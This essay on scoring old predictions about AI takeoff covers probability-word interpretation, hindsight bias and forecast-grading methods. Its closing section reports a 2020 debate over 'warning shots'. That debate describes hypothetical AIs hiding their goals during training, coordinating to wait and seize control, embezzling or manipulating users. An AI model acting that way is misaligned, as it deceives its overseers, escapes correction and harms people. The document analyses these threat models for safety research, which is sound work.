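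OpenAI's DALL-E 2 failed. In September 2022, three months into a three-year bet, Alexander declared victory based on pictures from Google's Imagen, but an independent evaluation found them insufficient. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, another image generator, fell short in January 2024. Unconfirmed reports suggested that Imagen 3 might have passed by late 2024. ChatGPT 4o met the terms in June 2025, the month of the deadline.

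These terms were better than those of almost any takeoff claim because they fixed the prompts, a pass mark and a date. Their weak point was the word "accurate". Even a clairvoyant who could see every pixel would have to ask how badly a bird can sit on a shoulder before it no longer counts as being on it. The person who first judged accuracy also stood to win. His ruling came almost three years before the final one, which is a large error in a dispute about how fast AI is progressing.

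Similar arguments continued after the bet ended. A harder prompt had produced a picture of a fox with a basketball and a raven, and readers disagreed about whether the ball was red or orange, whether the raven's perch was part of the fox, and whether the bird was holding its key or the key was stuck to its beak. The bettors could have avoided most of these arguments by agreeing to show each picture to three strangers, ask them to describe it, and count an element if two of the three mentioned it unprompted.

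The bet also shows the trade-off between rigor and relevance. Alexander presented the result as evidence against the idea that AI merely parrots patterns without understanding. A critic replied that well-known examples are a poor test of general ability because developers can train their systems on them. The bet settled whether AI could draw those scenes by June 2025, but it could not settle the argument about understanding.

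### How differently people read "likely"

Once the event is clear, the scorer needs a probability. A dictionary of probability words is a poor source for one, because official scales differ even on "likely" and writers on AI takeoff had not adopted any of these scales. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% to the UN's climate panel and 60–90% to NATO.

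Ordinary readers differ far more. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that some people who use Scottish avalanche forecasts took "likely" to mean less than 10%, while others took it to mean 100%. Of 19 professional avalanche forecasters, ten took "likely" to mean 50% or less. People may read the word this low because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high. Writers who fear an AI catastrophe may also use words like "likely" for low probabilities.

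"Possible" is even vaguer. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarizes studies in which people used or understood it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one.

Averages over many people are more informative. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pools studies in which "very likely" averaged 84% and "rare" 10%, although individual answers varied widely. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that several reviews found each person fairly consistent over time, though other studies dispute this. If people are consistent, the same readers should read every text the scorer wants to compare, so that a reader who takes probability words to be strong does so for all of them.

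### The inferred probability method

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, developed a method for scoring texts whose authors gave no numbers. It has four steps:

1. **Extract the events.** A researcher lists every future event in the text, following a fixed procedure and keeping close to the original wording. Events that depend on some other event stay off the list.
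2. **Infer the probabilities.** Several readers study the whole text and write down how probable it makes each event sound, whatever they believe themselves. If the text gives no deadline, the researcher sets one and the readers answer for that period. They may decline to answer. The researcher averages their numbers.
3. **Judge the events.** Other people investigate separately whether each event happened. They see neither the text nor the readers' numbers, and the wording they receive does not reveal whether the author expected the event. They can answer true, probably true, don't know, probably false or false.
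4. **Compute the accuracy.** From here on, the researcher treats the inferred probabilities like any other numerical forecasts.

Four events from a 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq show how this works. The error is the absolute difference between the average probability and the outcome.

| Event, January 2007 to mid-2009 | Three readers | Average | Two judges | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab groups in Kirkuk violently resist Kurdish encroachment | 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.88 | Yes, don't know | 0.12 |
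| Outside actors are not a major driver of violence in Iraq | 0.80, 0.85, no answer | 0.83 | No, don't know | 0.83 |
| Syria provides a safe haven for exiled Iraqi Baathists | 0.90, 0.95, 0.70 | 0.85 | Yes, yes | 0.15 |
| Turkey eliminates a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq | 0.70, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes, no | None |

The estimate described Turkey only as "determined" to eliminate the safe haven. That is an intention, so readers had to guess how likely Turkey was to succeed. Predictions about what governments or AI developers will want to do have the same problem.

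Lehner and colleagues tested the method on 14 documents about international politics: nine from the forecasting company Stratfor, three from the defense publisher Jane's and two US intelligence estimates. The documents contained 237 events. Three people read all 14 documents, and all three gave a probability for 201 of the events. On those events, their intraclass correlation was about 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. One reader still gave higher probabilities on average (0.71) than another (0.62).

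When two judges both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. In the end, 115 events counted as true, 72 counted as false, and 50, about a fifth of the total, had no usable verdict. Keeping phrases like "major driver" left those 50 unresolved. Stastny and Lehner, who rewrote most of their questions, had to drop only two of 105 as impossible to resolve.

The judges' disagreements indicate how often each was wrong. If every judge is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, two judges agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this equal to the agreement rate of 0.79 gives a ≈ 0.88. Lehner and colleagues corrected for such errors and found that their results hardly changed. For example, of the 51 events with an inferred probability of about 0.9, 41 (80%) came true, and the correction raised this to 84%.

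The mean absolute error over all scored events was 0.356. This looks poor, since a forecaster who always said 50% would get 0.50. Yet the documents were fairly well *calibrated*: on average, the share of events that came true differed from the stated probability by only 0.11. The error was high largely because of what the authors chose to write about. They skipped the obvious and mostly discussed things they considered probable but uncertain. Someone who says 75% every time, and is right 75% of the time, still has an expected error of

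0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375.

Writers on takeoff made a similar selection, so a middling score would not show that they were bad forecasters. The scorer needs to compare them with a second writer on the same questions. The Brier score is a better choice here than absolute error, which rewards exaggerated probabilities. Lehner and colleagues chose absolute error because it is easy to understand, and did not claim that it was a proper scoring rule.

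Most of these readers worked years after the events, so they might have assigned higher probabilities to things they knew had happened. For three Stratfor documents, however, they assigned probabilities near the start of the forecast period, and the error was lower (0.31) than for comparable documents they read afterwards (0.38). Knowledge of the outcome should have produced the opposite pattern. But the two sets cover different years, and one may have been easier to forecast. Lehner and colleagues advise including some readers who know nothing about the subject.

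### Whether readers report the text or their own beliefs

Stastny and Lehner later applied the method to 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports and compared the results with the prediction market. The mean absolute error was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market. The reports were also badly calibrated this time. Of the 24 events that readers rated roughly 70% likely, only eight happened.

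Some of that error may come from turning the wording into a precise event. A report that warns of "widespread violence" can be reasonable even if no single week brings 100 deaths. If a reader uses the report's tone to estimate the probability of 100 deaths in a week, the report will look overconfident. Readers should therefore see the exact threshold and judge how likely the text suggests that event is, regardless of the text's tone.

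Readers also disagreed more than in the first study. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their numbers were 0.5 or more apart. Stastny and Lehner regard wide disagreement as evidence that a report made no meaningful forecast.

In *Too soon to tell*, the psychologist David Mandel (2019) doubted that the readers' numbers reflected what the texts meant. Each reader had written down a personal forecast before reading the report, and Mandel calculated a correlation of 0.52 between these forecasts and the numbers they then inferred. The personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market, with a Brier score of 0.194 against 0.188, while the inferred numbers were less accurate, at 0.252. He concluded that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it.

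Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that some correlation between readers' inferred numbers and their own forecasts is unavoidable. Someone who guesses next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copies a published forecast will produce two similar lists, because both will show higher temperatures in summer. To estimate how much correlation arises this way, Lehner and Stastny compared each reader's inferred numbers with other readers' personal forecasts, which could not have influenced them. That correlation averaged 0.26, while the correlation with the reader's own forecasts averaged 0.43. The squares of these figures differ by about 0.12, so they attributed very roughly 12% of the variation in inferred numbers to readers' own beliefs.

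This convincingly answers the claim that the numbers are mostly personal opinion, but 12% is enough to affect a close comparison. Personal opinion may have more influence on judgments about AI risk than on those about the politics of a distant country, because people have strong feelings about AI risk. A scorer can reduce this influence by asking for the inferred number before the personal belief, and can then measure what remains in the same way.

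Lehner and Stastny also rejected the idea that a text contains one true probability. An author who writes "fair chance" may have no number in mind. In their view, the method scores a text as its readers understand it. A low score for an old essay on takeoff therefore shows that the essay gave readers a poor picture of the future, but not necessarily that its author held poor beliefs.

### Three readers and one sentence

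Suppose a writer in 2020 said, "My default expectation is no warning shot." The scorer has defined "warning shot" and set a deadline, and three people read the whole text. The first thinks "default" means only slightly more likely than not, and gives 55% to no warning shot. The second gives 80%. The third notices that all the writer's plans assume there will be no warning, and gives 90%. The corresponding probabilities of a warning shot are 45%, 20% and 10%.

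| Source of the number | Probability of a warning shot | Brier score if one happens | Brier score if none happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Second reader | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Third reader | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Average probability | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |

If a warning shot happens, the writer's score could be anything from 0.30 to 0.81, depending on the reader. Publishing only the 0.56 would hide this. It would also flatter the writer slightly, because the average of the three readers' scores is 0.58. The difference follows from a general rule. For K readers with probabilities pₖ, whose average is p̄, and an outcome o,

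(1/K) Σ (pₖ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + (1/K) Σ (pₖ − p̄)²

The last term is the variance of the readers' probabilities, here about 0.02. Variance can't be negative, so averaging the probabilities before scoring never gives a worse score than averaging the scores, and the gap grows as readers disagree more. Averaging first therefore rewards vague writing. Stastny and Lehner calculated their errors both ways and reached the same conclusions. With only a handful of takeoff claims, though, the choice could matter, so the scorer should make it in advance.

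It is safer to carry all three numbers through to the final comparison. If a rival gave a warning shot a 60% chance and one happens, the rival scores 0.16 and beats the writer on every reading. A rival who said 35% would score 0.42, which beats the second and third readings but loses to the first. In that case, the text is too vague to show who did better. The scorer can also set a limit beforehand, perhaps a gap of 0.5 between the highest and lowest readings, beyond which the sentence counts as a slogan and gets no score.

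### Why not ask the author?

Many of the people who wrote about takeoff before 2023 are still active and could say what they meant, but they now know much of what happened. Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to remember "fair chance" as a low probability if the event didn't happen and as a high one if it did. This can happen even to honest writers, and the next section describes experiments on this hindsight bias.

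In 1961 US military chiefs told President Kennedy that a CIA plan to overthrow the Cuban government had a "fair chance" of success. Kennedy took this as encouraging, and the invasion at the Bay of Pigs failed. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant about 25%. He gave that figure after the failure, when a low number made his advice look better, so it may not be what he meant at the time. People often tell the story to show how badly words communicate probabilities, and it may well show that.

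What an author wrote at the time is much stronger evidence than what the author says today. Along with the main text, the readers can see a comment from the same month, a bet, or a number in another post. A number the author supplies today is most useful when it goes against the author's interest, such as when someone volunteers that they were 95% sure of something that did not happen.

### Language models as readers

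Human readers are slow and expensive, so a scorer may want to use language models instead. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave similar probabilities, but tended to go higher. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent but increased the differences between models.

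They also tested whether each model used words consistently. A model chose a word for a given number, then turned that word back into a number in a separate conversation. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. Four small models missed by more than 25, which is worse than always answering 50.

Even when a model reads words consistently, its opinions can affect the probability it infers, as they do in people. According to Petridis and colleagues, Belem and colleagues found that models infer a higher probability from the same expression when they believe the statement it accompanies. The effect was much larger in models than in people. This matters a lot for old predictions about AI, because a model from 2026 has probably learned both how events turned out and what people have since written about the predictions.

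In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how models use such words in their own answers. They collected the numbers people attach to 115 expressions and found that models often use "possible" with much less doubt than people do. A scorer should therefore ask a model for a number directly, without first having it paraphrase the text.

These experiments concern single expressions and short answers, while a takeoff essay may have statements of confidence spread over several pages. For now, a model is best used as an extra reader whose numbers the scorer reports separately. Several models should not count as independent readers, since they were trained on much of the same text. A scorer can usefully change the names, dates and technology in a passage so that the model can't recognize the prediction, and see whether its number changes.

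## Judging outcomes without hindsight or moved goalposts

Anyone who writes scoring rules today for a claim made between 2018 and 2022 already knows much of what happened. Suppose the claim predicted a warning shot, and a scorer who is defining "warning shot" by the damage done remembers that the costliest accident so far did $8 million of damage. The claim is true if the scorer sets the threshold at $5 million but false at $10 million, and an honest scorer could defend either round number.

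Knowing the outcome can distort the choice of criteria, the probability a reader infers from an old text, and ratings of how hard an event was to foresee. It matters less when a judge only has to decide whether a well-defined event happened. The main danger there is *moving the goalposts*, which means reinterpreting a claim, or changing what counts as fulfilling it, after seeing the outcome.

### What the hindsight experiments found

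*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the founding experiments. Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how probable each of four outcomes had been. One group got only the account. Four other groups were each also told that a different one of the outcomes had happened, so three of them were told something false.

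| Outcome of the war | Average probability from students who knew no outcome | Average from students who believed this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. Outcomes that had seemed unlikely gained the most. Only 2.1% of students treated the outcome as inevitable by giving it 100%.

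The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. The account of the war said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought Britain had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Somebody rereading a 2020 essay on takeoff will likewise tend to notice the passages that fit what happened later.

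It can be reasonable to revise a probability after learning the outcome. If someone draws two red and two blue balls from an urn and then another blue one, the fifth draw is evidence that the urn holds more blue balls than red. But that draw can't have influenced what anyone thought before it. Fischhoff therefore told another 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points too probable on average. In a further experiment with 94 students, those who knew the outcome guessed how others had answered without knowing it, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure is significantly below the original 10.8.

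People also misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students for the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visit to China (such as a meeting with Mao), his subsequent visit to the Soviet Union, or both. Some time after each trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten.

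When students believed an event had happened, about three quarters of them tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they really had. Fewer, 57%, tended to remember giving too low a probability to events that had not happened. The first error affected 67% of students who recalled their forecasts after two weeks and 84% of those who did so after three to six months. Authors who now recall what they meant in 2020 are looking back six years.

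Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers for events that students believed had happened:

remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability (both in percent)

A student who had said 20% would typically remember saying about 61%. The exact figure is uncertain because some points on the graph rest on five or fewer answers, but errors of this size would hide most surprises. Students believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, but that very few of the events they remembered rating below 30% had. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes the same experiment and says that intelligence analysts also seldom seem very surprised by events, or seldom show it.

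### How large the bias is, and what reduces it

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found an average effect of r = 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. These results are closer than they look. With two groups of equal size, a correlation r corresponds to a difference of

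d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

standard deviations, so 0.17 becomes about 0.35. If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who do not. Both teams found larger effects for general-knowledge questions of the kind an almanac answers, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones for real events and case histories.

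FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an average difference of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. Both failed replications also looked for a link with depression, so they may not be independent. The bias is well established across many studies, but its size varies too much for a scorer to correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount, such as ten points, from everyone's answer.

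*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was, on average, no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it.

The most promising remedy for hindsight bias is to explain how things could have gone differently. Hal Arkes and colleagues told physicians which of several possible diagnoses had proved correct, and had some of them first give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true. Those who gave reasons showed less hindsight bias, but still some. Two or three alternatives are enough, because people who struggle to think of more may conclude that the real outcome was inevitable. Expertise seems to help mainly in fields such as weather forecasting, where people quickly and repeatedly learn whether they were right, and experts on AI takeoff have had no such practice.

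*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* also suggests that reconstructing how things looked in the past might help. For takeoff claims, before readers give a number, a scorer can show them articles and forum posts from before the claim and ask them to write down one way the event could have failed to happen. No one has shown that this removes the bias in a dispute like this one, so written records from the time remain better evidence than anyone's reconstruction.

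The LessWrong post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* lists developments its author had missed, including the jump in public concern about AI after ChatGPT and the wide release of early general-purpose AI on the internet. The author felt that these "could" have been foreseen, but wondered whether that was hindsight bias. One commenter replied that he had always had something like this in mind, and cited publications from 2015 and 2018 about companies' financial incentives to deploy AI. He also distinctly remembered writing comments that these incentives made arguments about AI escaping from confinement irrelevant, but he couldn't find them. Only the publications can earn him credit for foresight, because no one can check the missing comments.

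### How forecasters defend a failed prediction

Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for many years and went back to those who had been wrong. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* lists seven ways they defended their beliefs. CXO Advisory, an investment research site that reviewed the book, says that experts use such defenses to "justify thought processes that produced bad forecasts". *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) adds that a forecaster whose prediction seems to have failed can always say "it almost happened" or "it will happen eventually".

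Both sides of the takeoff debate can use all seven. In the invented examples below, the optimist expected a slow takeoff with warnings and time to respond, and the pessimist expected a sudden jump with neither.

| Defense | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | "I said governments would act once they had a clear warning. They never got one." | "I said AI would jump ahead once it could redesign itself. Nobody has let it." |
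| Something from outside interfered | "A war distracted the politicians." | "A chip shortage held back the leading project." |
| It almost happened | "The safety bill failed by two votes." | "That system would have escaped if one engineer had gone home early." |
| Only the timing was off | "The warning shot will come next year." | "The jump is still ahead of us." |
| Nobody can predict such things | "Politics is chaotic." | "Breakthroughs are unpredictable." |
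| It was the right mistake to make | "Expecting to have time got people working on good laws." | "It was better to prepare for a disaster that never came." |
| An unlikely thing happened | "I said 80%, and we got the other 20%." | "I said 80%, and we got the other 20%." |

Some of these defenses may be true. An 80% forecast should fail one time in five, and a claim with a stated condition is void if the condition was never met. But people use these defenses almost entirely after failures. Few forecasters volunteer that a correct prediction almost failed. In Tetlock's research, experts who strongly defended a failed forecast also changed their minds less than those who did not.

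A fair scorer who excuses failed predictions because the outcome was close also discounts successful ones for the same reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave AI better odds of winning an Olympiad gold medal than Paul Christiano did, and AI won one, but Epoch AI pointed out that the medal depended partly on that year's problems. If Christiano can argue that the medal almost didn't happen, Yudkowsky can make the same kind of argument about a prediction he got wrong.

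Forecasters also use a more elaborate version of "it almost happened" to protect a theory from other people's near misses. They admit that history nearly took another course, but claim that other forces would soon have pushed it back. For example, a pessimist might say that even if the safety bill had passed, companies would have found a way around it within a year. This may be correct, but a scorer can't award points for it because it's a new prediction about a world nobody can observe.

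### How much credit a near miss deserves

Tetlock recomputed the experts' scores in response to their complaints. He adjusted for some experts having had harder questions, and for some having exaggerated a danger because they considered a missed disaster worse than a false alarm. Where experts disputed what had happened, he tried scoring them by their own version of events. He also gave partial credit for forecasts that had nearly come true or had the timing wrong. The adjustments narrowed the gap between his better and worse forecasters, but only extremely generous ones could close it.

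A simplified version of partial credit shows how quickly generosity gets out of hand. Let c be the share of the gap between forecast and outcome that the scorer forgives. The Brier score for one prediction becomes

(1 − c)² × (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o the outcome, as before. A 90% forecast that fails scores 0.81 with no forgiveness, about 0.46 if the scorer forgives a quarter of the gap, and about 0.20 if the scorer forgives half. Always saying 50% earns 0.25 without any favors. So a forecaster who is 90% confident and wrong every time can beat the coin-flipper by persuading the scorer that every failure was half a success.

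Giving credit to predictions with the wrong date causes similar trouble. Kokotajlo's story about the years 2022 to 2026 put US chip export controls in 2024, two years too late. If scorers allowed an error of two years either way, any event the story placed in 2024 would count as right if it happened at any point in the five years, so the date would add nothing to the prediction.

The safest course is to publish the strict score first. If the scorer also wants to give partial credit, they should fix the amount in advance, use the same amount for both camps, and deduct as much from predictions that barely came true as they add to those that barely failed. If the ranking of two forecasters depends on these adjustments, the evidence is too weak to rank them.

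### Two gradings of old technology forecasts

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions about life in 2009. In 2010 he divided them into 147 items and counted 127, or 86%, as entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the same material into 172 claims and asked volunteers to grade them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. A little over 40% of their grades were true or weakly true, and about as many were false or weakly false.

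Kurzweil and the volunteers graded the same predictions, divided up differently, and their results differ too much for anyone to rely on authors' grades of their own predictions. Armstrong again used volunteers to grade the book's predictions about 2019. More than half of their grades were outright "false", and only about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". As one would expect, the 20-year predictions did much worse than the ten-year ones. The volunteers could read Kurzweil's wording, so their opinion of him may have affected their grades.

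In 2022, Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, graded predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It used the three grades and the five-point difficulty rating that Spicer later borrowed for Kokotajlo's story. The last two columns show the results if a scorer leaves out the middle grade or counts it as a success.

| Writer | Right | Ambiguous or near miss | Wrong | Share right, leaving out the middle grade | Share right, counting the middle grade as right |
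|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 14 | 29 | 44% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 48 | 148 | 47% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 7 | 41 | 32% | 39% |

Heinlein comes last under both methods, but Clarke ranks above Asimov under the first and below him under the second, even though the grades are the same. The treatment of ambiguous cases also determines whether Asimov counts as right more often than wrong. Takeoff claims are at least as ambiguous as predictions about household gadgets, and there are far fewer of them, so a scorer should expect such reversals.

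Neither grading tests probabilities, because Kurzweil and the novelists mostly said that things would happen without saying how likely they were. A hit rate of 45% could be excellent if the predictions were bold, but poor if they were safe. Difficulty ratings are supposed to correct for this, but the graders assigned them decades later, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that correct predictions will look easier than they were. Forecasters who foresaw something surprising would then get too little credit.

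### A protocol for judges

A scorer can't forget the past few years, but can limit how much that knowledge affects the result.

1. **Freeze the wording and the criteria before collecting events.** The scorer publishes a dated copy of every claim, its resolution criteria and its scoring rule, and only then starts searching for incidents, laws or statistics. Since the scorer will already know the most famous events, someone who doesn't follow AI should draft the thresholds from the original text, and one person from each camp should approve them.

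2. **Keep the judges from seeing the forecasts.** As in the method of Lehner and colleagues, the judges get only a description of the event. AI specialists may still guess which side predicted it, so the scorer should mix in events that nobody predicted, and should word the questions so that "yes" helps the optimists about as often as it helps the pessimists.

3. **Use judges from opposing camps.** For example, two judges might have expected a slow takeoff and two a fast one. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, among them Tetlock (2025), explored the limits of such *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents do research together, in debates about AI risk. Judges have an easier job than debaters, because they don't have to agree on how dangerous AI is, only on whether a court found that a particular system caused a particular loss.

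4. **Publish the disagreements.** Each judge gives a verdict and a short reason before seeing the others'. If the judges split by camp, the scorer reports the claim as disputed and computes the score both ways. A 90% forecast of a warning shot would then score either 0.01 or 0.81, and readers can see that the dispute matters more than any refinement of the formula.

5. **Log every change.** Some criteria will turn out to be unworkable, for instance because an agency stops publishing the statistic they depend on. The scorer may repair them, but records the old text, the new text, the date, the reason and who already knew the likely outcome. If the repair changes the verdict, the scorer reports both verdicts.

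The first step is the hardest to carry out honestly. A volunteer who has never heard of the major AI incidents of the past few years may also not understand what a writer in 2020 was worried about. Using lenient, middle and strict versions of each event helps here too, because a scorer who knows the outcome can then choose only how to space the thresholds, and has to show the result for all three.

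The protocol also can't correct for a biased selection of claims, and it takes a lot of work. Four judges who each spend an hour on each of 50 claims need 200 hours, not counting the time to infer probabilities. If fewer hours are available, it would be better to score ten claims this way than to grade 50 by intuition.

### Language models with an early training cut-off

A language model trained only on text from before 2021 contains no record of later events, so in principle it could give an estimate free of hindsight. A scorer could ask it for the probability of an event and convert the answer into a measure of surprise:

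surprise in bits = −log₂ p

An event with a 50% probability carries one bit of surprise, and one with a 12.5% probability carries three. These surprise scores could replace the difficulty ratings that Arb Research and Spicer had to assign from memory.

It is hard to keep later knowledge out of a model's training data. OpenAI said that most of the text used to pretrain GPT-4, released in March 2023, ended in September 2021, but that the training data included a small amount of more recent material. A web page dated 2019 may contain a paragraph added in 2023. After pretraining, developers also train the model to answer questions, using examples that people write after the cut-off.

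Even a little leakage can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a clean model would give an event 10%, but the leaked text makes the model behave as if it already knew the answer in 30% of its attempts. Its average probability becomes

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37

and the surprise falls from about 3.3 bits to 1.4. An event that few people had expected now looks like something close to an even bet. The error also always makes real events look more foreseeable, just as hindsight bias does in people.

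A scorer can test a model for leaks of later text by asking about facts that nobody could have deduced in advance, such as the name of the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. If the model answers "ChatGPT", it has seen later text. It may still have absorbed something less specific, such as the fact that chatbots became popular, even if it fails to answer.

The choice of question can also reveal the answer. Someone who asks a 2021 model about US controls on chip exports to China has chosen that topic because the controls came into force. The scorer should therefore add questions about comparable measures that never took effect, and word all the questions the same way.

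An old model may also be a bad forecaster. If it gives an event a 5% chance, the event may have been surprising, or the model may have understood little about politics. The scorer can check this by giving the model a few hundred ordinary questions from the same years and seeing whether events it rates at 5% happen about 5% of the time. A newer and more capable model trained only on old text would forecast better, but somebody would have to pay for the training and verify the date of every document.

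For now, such models are more useful for ranking events by surprise than for measuring how surprising any one event was. A probability that someone recorded at the time is better evidence. In early 2022, Christiano gave the Olympiad medal a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. These estimates show how surprising the medal was to two informed people, and later knowledge can't have influenced them.

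## Testing "there will be warning shots"

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger doubted that there would be a warning shot before an AI catastrophe. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought some kinds of warning shot were nearly certain. They disagreed partly about the future and partly about what "warning shot" meant, and a scorer has to separate these disagreements before looking at any incident.

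### Three meanings of the phrase

Kokotajlo asked on the forum LessWrong which warning shots were most plausible. He defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI. He later specified that over half of those who had been skeptical or dismissive must change their minds. His example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that tries to take over the world but gets no further than North Korea.

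He thought such events unlikely, because an AI too weak to succeed would usually be too weak to frighten anyone. An AI in the narrow range where it could frighten people but not succeed would probably realize this and wait. He thought the most plausible scenario was an AI with little to gain from waiting gambling on a 1% chance of success. He put the probability of something like that at about 5%.

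Paul Christiano replied that this was a high bar, and that covid-19 would probably fail it as a warning about pandemics. He expected plenty of warning shots by a more normal standard, with AI employees embezzling funds, AI assistants threatening and manipulating their users, and AI soldiers deserting. Kokotajlo agreed that the high bar explained their disagreement. Smaller incidents could qualify if they only had to change the minds of 10% of skeptics. He also accepted that a series of minor events should count if it gradually persuaded people. His definition therefore has two versions, and a scorer should test both.

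Hubinger defines a warning shot for any danger X as a situation where "a deployed model causes obvious, real-world harm" because of X, so finding deception in a laboratory test does not count. His forecast was about *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI behaves well during training only because it is hiding different goals. For that danger, he wrote, "my expectation is that we won't get a warning shot at all."

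Shah counted an event as a warning shot if it could create a consensus among experts, and he included laboratory findings. One of his examples was a well-known experiment with a boat-racing video game, in which a badly chosen reward led an AI to pursue something other than winning the race. Kokotajlo had been assuming that a warning shot would have to kill somebody or lose millions of dollars. He thought the boat experiment was already evidence of danger, but not enough to alarm most people.

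### What they disagreed about once the words were clear

Shah listed five ways a warning about deception might come:

- An AI too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad, which makes it clear that stronger systems built the same way would deceive people.
- A misaligned but incompetent AI tries to deceive people and gets caught.
- A competent one is about to be replaced and tries a plan it knows will probably fail.
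- A person demonstrates convincingly that an AI is misaligned.
- Another AI demonstrates it.

Shah put much of his probability on the first, second and fourth. Hubinger replied that he wouldn't call the first or fourth a warning shot for deception, since the first involves no deceptive model and in the fourth nobody is harmed before the discovery. He concluded that much of their disagreement might be about the term, because he didn't disagree with Shah about what researchers would find in laboratories.

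They still disagreed about deployed systems. Training an advanced AI costs far more than running it, so Hubinger expected most AIs in use to be copies or close relatives of one another, and therefore either all aligned or all misaligned. Misaligned AIs could cooperate, wait for the best moment and act together, leaving people no chance to recover. Shah thought this required a sudden jump in what AIs could do together. Humans are also very similar to one another, but they don't delay every deception until they can take over the world.

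Kokotajlo defended Hubinger by comparing the AIs to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The sailors grow stronger gradually, but the captain may get no warning because they keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. Shah accepted this for attempts to take over the world but thought it told us little about lesser crimes. The comparison works well for Hubinger's narrow forecast, but it doesn't show that AIs will refrain from theft or fraud in the meantime, and Christiano's forecast was about such crimes.

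Some of their numbers were therefore compatible. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that an AI will commit something like a crime, and a 10% chance that such an event would convert half the skeptics. The chance of a warning shot in Kokotajlo's original sense is then

0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09.

The same person can say "almost certainly" to Shah and "almost certainly not" to Kokotajlo without changing their mind about anything.

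### Gwern's objection

Gwern, an independent essayist, argued in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that there will be no warning shots because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who say they will take a danger seriously after a warning shot mean only that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them. One observer may see an incident as a warning while another sees the same incident as an easily patched bug.

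Gwern also defines a warning shot as an event in which nothing bad happens. If soldiers fire at a car approaching a checkpoint and kill the people inside, newspapers report a shooting rather than a warning shot. Hubinger's definition, however, requires real-world harm. An AI that killed ten people would satisfy it, but Gwern would call that a disaster.

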